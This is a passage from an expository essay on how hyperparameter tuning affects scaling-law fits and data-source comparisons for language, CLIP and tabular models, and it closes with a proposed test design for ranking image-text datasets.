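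A smooth loss curve can also come from a flawed recipe. Kaplan's settings made the loss of small models too high, and his formula made their compute too low. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the loss curve from the first recipe almost matches the one from the last. However, Porian and colleagues found that only the fully tuned results followed a power law with a floor well enough to extrapolate. They suggest using such a fit as a sign of good settings, which seems a useful but weak check.

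The two text sources, however, gave reassuringly similar results. From the first recipe to the last, the exponent fell by about 0.34 on both, and within any one recipe the sources never differed by more than 0.03. The team had tuned its settings only on RefinedWeb and reused them on OpenWebText2, so hyperparameters found on one source worked about as well on the other. Two sources of English web text are perhaps more alike than Flickr and Wikipedia images are, and the exponent here is for the best model size rather than for error. Still, of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether a recipe favours one source.

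### How thorough a search has to be

Lourie and colleagues asked how many hyperparameter combinations a researcher has to try before a scaling law appears. They trained language models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, fitted a law to the best results, and tested it on models of up to 268 million parameters. They drew the combinations at random at each size.

With 4 hyperparameter combinations per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit. With 64, a law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. The law holds only for models with well-tuned hyperparameters, which a small search doesn't find.

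Good hyperparameter settings are rare for small models. About 7.9% of the combinations brought a model with 4 million parameters within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. For a model with 134 million parameters, the share was 28.1%. If n combinations are drawn independently, the chance that at least one is this good is 1 − (1 − share)ⁿ.

| Combinations tried | 4 million parameters | 134 million parameters |
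|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 99.5% | nearly 100% |

Trying four hyperparameter settings at each size usually misses the good region for the small model but finds it for the larger one. Using the same number of trials at every size therefore leaves the small models worse tuned and makes the curve too steep.

Other choices made less difference. The team counted parameters in six different ways, and each gave a reasonable law. This doesn't contradict the large effect of the last layer in the Kaplan case, because the two studies measured different things. A law for the loss can look reasonable under any count even if the best division between model and data shifts.

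The vision studies did very little tuning compared with a search of 256 hyperparameter combinations. But CLIP's B/32 model has 151 million parameters, and if CLIP behaves like these language models, a dozen or so combinations might be enough for it. The datasets of 1 million pairs that Nguyen and colleagues used are a bigger concern, because sensitivity to hyperparameters depends on dataset size as well as model size.

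Thorough tuning doesn't make distant forecasts reliable either. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimated floors varied widely.

They had the same difficulty when they compared networks that rescale their internal signals before each block (pre-norm) with networks that do so after it (post-norm). Pre-norm did better at every size where the law was reliable. The fit predicted that post-norm would eventually win if each design had its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. The second crossing of CLIP and MaMMUT looks very much like this case.

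Language-model researchers can compare recipes by training loss when the training text is the same, because models with the same loss then tend to have the same abilities. This doesn't hold when the text differs, so Lourie and colleagues recommend their method only for work that keeps the data fixed. Researchers comparing data sources have to use scores on actual tasks, which scale less regularly. In an earlier study from 2025, Lourie and others found that as few as 39% of such tasks scaled reliably. ImageNet accuracy has followed smooth curves in nearly every study since 2017, so it is probably one of the more reliable tasks, but accuracy on smaller or more unusual test sets may scale less reliably.

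### Rules for choosing the settings

A full search at every size is expensive, so some researchers fit a second kind of scaling law, which predicts the best hyperparameters. Chen, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search*, write such a law as

θ* = k·M^α·D^β

where θ* is the best value of a setting such as the learning rate, M is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and k, α and β are constants to fit. A developer measures θ* on small models and calculates it for the large one.

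The measurements can use more compute than they save. One team trained over 3,700 language models, using nearly a million GPU-hours, to establish the law for learning rate and batch size. Chen and colleagues reduce the compute needed by using the results of all earlier runs to choose the next one. Their program uses a statistical model of how the loss depends on the settings to pick the run that should most reduce the uncertainty about α, β and k per unit of compute, which is usually a small run. The method reached accurate laws with less than a tenth of the compute of a grid search.

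Published rules for choosing hyperparameters contradict each other, though. *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites one paper that advises raising the learning rate as the dataset grows, another that advises lowering it, and a third that advises leaving it unchanged.

They suggest that such studies look at too few settings at once. In their experiments with a 164-million-parameter language model, the loss after the early part of training depended on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). Two runs had almost the same loss curve even though one had eight times the learning rate, because it also had one-eighth the weight decay. They also cite a 2024 report of the same effect in image classification, where accuracy hardly changed as long as the product stayed the same.

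If this holds for CLIP, a rule for the learning rate is of little use unless it also specifies the weight decay. Tuning would also take less compute, since one could fix the learning rate and search over the weight decay alone.

None of these formulas has a term for the data source. If images from Reddit need a lower learning rate than images from Wikipedia, a rule fitted to one source will give a poor learning rate for the other. Porian and colleagues saw no sign of this with their two sources of text, though they mention that another team, DeepSeek, got an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2. DeepSeek attributed this to the quality of the text, but Porian and colleagues suspect repeated data.

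### Why the trends may hold anyway

These problems probably matter less for images than they seem to. Models become less sensitive to hyperparameters as they and their datasets grow, so bad tuning should not distort comparisons with hundreds of millions of images much. Cherti and colleagues found that large changes in batch size moved accuracy by at most half a point, which is consistent with this. A slightly wrong batch size also could not explain a gap as large as the six points between CLIP L/14 models trained on LAION and DFN.

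The fading sensitivity to hyperparameters at larger scales supports the ranking of datasets at the largest size more than it supports the slope of the accuracy curve. Poor settings that reduce accuracy only in small models still make the curve steeper. The large runs are therefore enough to judge which of two existing datasets is better, but predicting which would gain more from another tenfold increase also requires accurate results from the small runs.

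Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, altered the parameter counts behind the Chinchilla law in four ways and found that its main results survived sizeable changes. Additive and systematic errors did the most damage, and could make the flat ratio of text to parameters rise or fall. Kaplan's omission of the last layer is an error of this kind, because it is large for small models and small for large ones. The study altered numbers in an existing analysis, so it doesn't show what would happen if the models had been trained with different settings.

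The exponent might also depend more on the data than on the training method, as Hestness and colleagues proposed in 2017. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko tested this in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026), using eight datasets of tabular data, such as weather records and flight delays, and training sets from 10,000 to about 10 million rows. They tuned most methods separately at each size, with 100 trials each time, which is far more careful tuning than in any of the image studies.

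They then fitted the standard power law with a floor to 71 curves from nine methods. The fit was almost as good when all the methods shared one exponent per dataset as when each had its own, with R² falling by less than 0.01 on seven of the eight datasets. The shared exponent ranged from 0.006 to 0.34 across datasets. If images behave the same way, changing the method or settings would shift a source's curve up or down without changing its slope, and rankings of data efficiency would be fairly robust.

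The data are compatible with a shared exponent, but each curve kept its own floor, which can compensate for a wrong exponent. R² can also be high for a poor fit when all the curves slope downwards. The evidence would be more convincing if the shared exponent had also predicted results at a size left out of the fit. Nearly all the methods were tuned, so the result doesn't show what happens without tuning.

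The same study also found a case where tuning reversed a trend. Several of the tables had test sets from a later period than the training data. Rubachev and colleagues chose the hyperparameters and stopping point of simple neural networks using validation rows from either the training period or the later one. The choice made little difference for small training sets. But on some tasks with more than about a million training rows, validating on the training period meant that more data improved accuracy on rows from that period and reduced it on later rows. When the validation rows came from the later period, accuracy on later rows generally kept improving or levelled off.

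The effect of model size split the same way. In a sweep of 95,700 networks, larger ones kept helping on familiar rows, and helped more as the training set grew. On the later rows, about 100,000 parameters were enough for most datasets. A source therefore has a separate tuned frontier for each kind of image on which a developer tunes.

Miller and colleagues found that changing hyperparameters leaves the linear trend intact for image models, but they varied training set size only with CIFAR-10 subsets of at most 40,000 pictures. The reversal in the tables appeared at much larger sizes. It may never appear for natural photographs, where accuracy on two test sets usually rises together, but the training sets in these sweeps are too small to rule it out.

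### A test for data sources

Nezhurina and colleagues tuned their runs but kept the size of each dataset fixed, while Nguyen and colleagues varied the size but used a single training recipe. A direct test would tune every source at every size, hold out the largest size, and see whether the ranking of the sources changes.

Five of the six sources that Nguyen and colleagues used have at least 9.6 million pairs, so each could supply subsets of 1.2, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 million. The sixth, Wikipedia, has only 5 million. The three smaller sizes would be used to fit the trend, and the largest to check its forecast. Each source would get the same network, range of settings and number of random trials. The settings should include the learning rate, weight decay, batch size, warm-up length and number of epochs, since a small subset may need more passes than a large one.

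The trials should not be spread evenly. For a straight line on log-log axes through three evenly spaced sizes, the forecast for the next size is

log E₄ = −⅔·log E₁ + ⅓·log E₂ + 4/3·log E₃

where E₁ is the error at the smallest size and E₄ the error at the held-out one. An error that is 10% too high at the smallest size lowers the forecast by about 6%. The same mistake at the middle size raises it by only 3%. The smallest size therefore deserves a thorough search, and it is also the cheapest place for one.

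Lourie and colleagues give a formula for how quickly a random hyperparameter search approaches the best result. After n trials, the expected gap shrinks as n^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of directions in which the settings matter. Running four times as many trials halves the gap if γ is 4 and reduces it to a sixteenth if γ is 1. In their language models, γ fell towards 1 as the models grew, so a few trials close much more of the gap in larger models.

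A reasonable plan might be 64 trials at each of the two smallest sizes, 32 at 4.8 million pairs and 16 at 9.6 million. With an average of 16 epochs per trial, that comes to about 8.6 billion samples per source and 43 billion for all five. Cherti and colleagues used 34 billion samples for a single model in their longest runs, so a university group with access to a supercomputer could easily run the test.

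The best result from 64 trials is partly due to luck. The winning settings would therefore need new runs with several different random seeds, and the curves should include only those runs. Two otherwise identical CLIP models differed by 0.4 points on ImageNet, so a gap of that size between two sources shouldn't be used to rank one above the other.

Running the original recipe alongside the tuned models at every size would give two rankings of the sources by slope and two forecasts for 9.6 million pairs. If the rankings agree, the differences in data efficiency that Nguyen and colleagues saw are probably real. If tuning reorders the sources, those differences came at least partly from the recipe, and the forecasts would show how much a developer would have lost by relying on them.

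The models should also be evaluated on the shifted tests, with hyperparameters chosen once on ImageNet-like validation images and once on sketches or household objects. The results for each training source should follow the same trend line in both cases. If a source's results departed from its line when the validation images changed, that would be the first sign in photographs of the reversal that Rubachev and colleagues found in tabular data.
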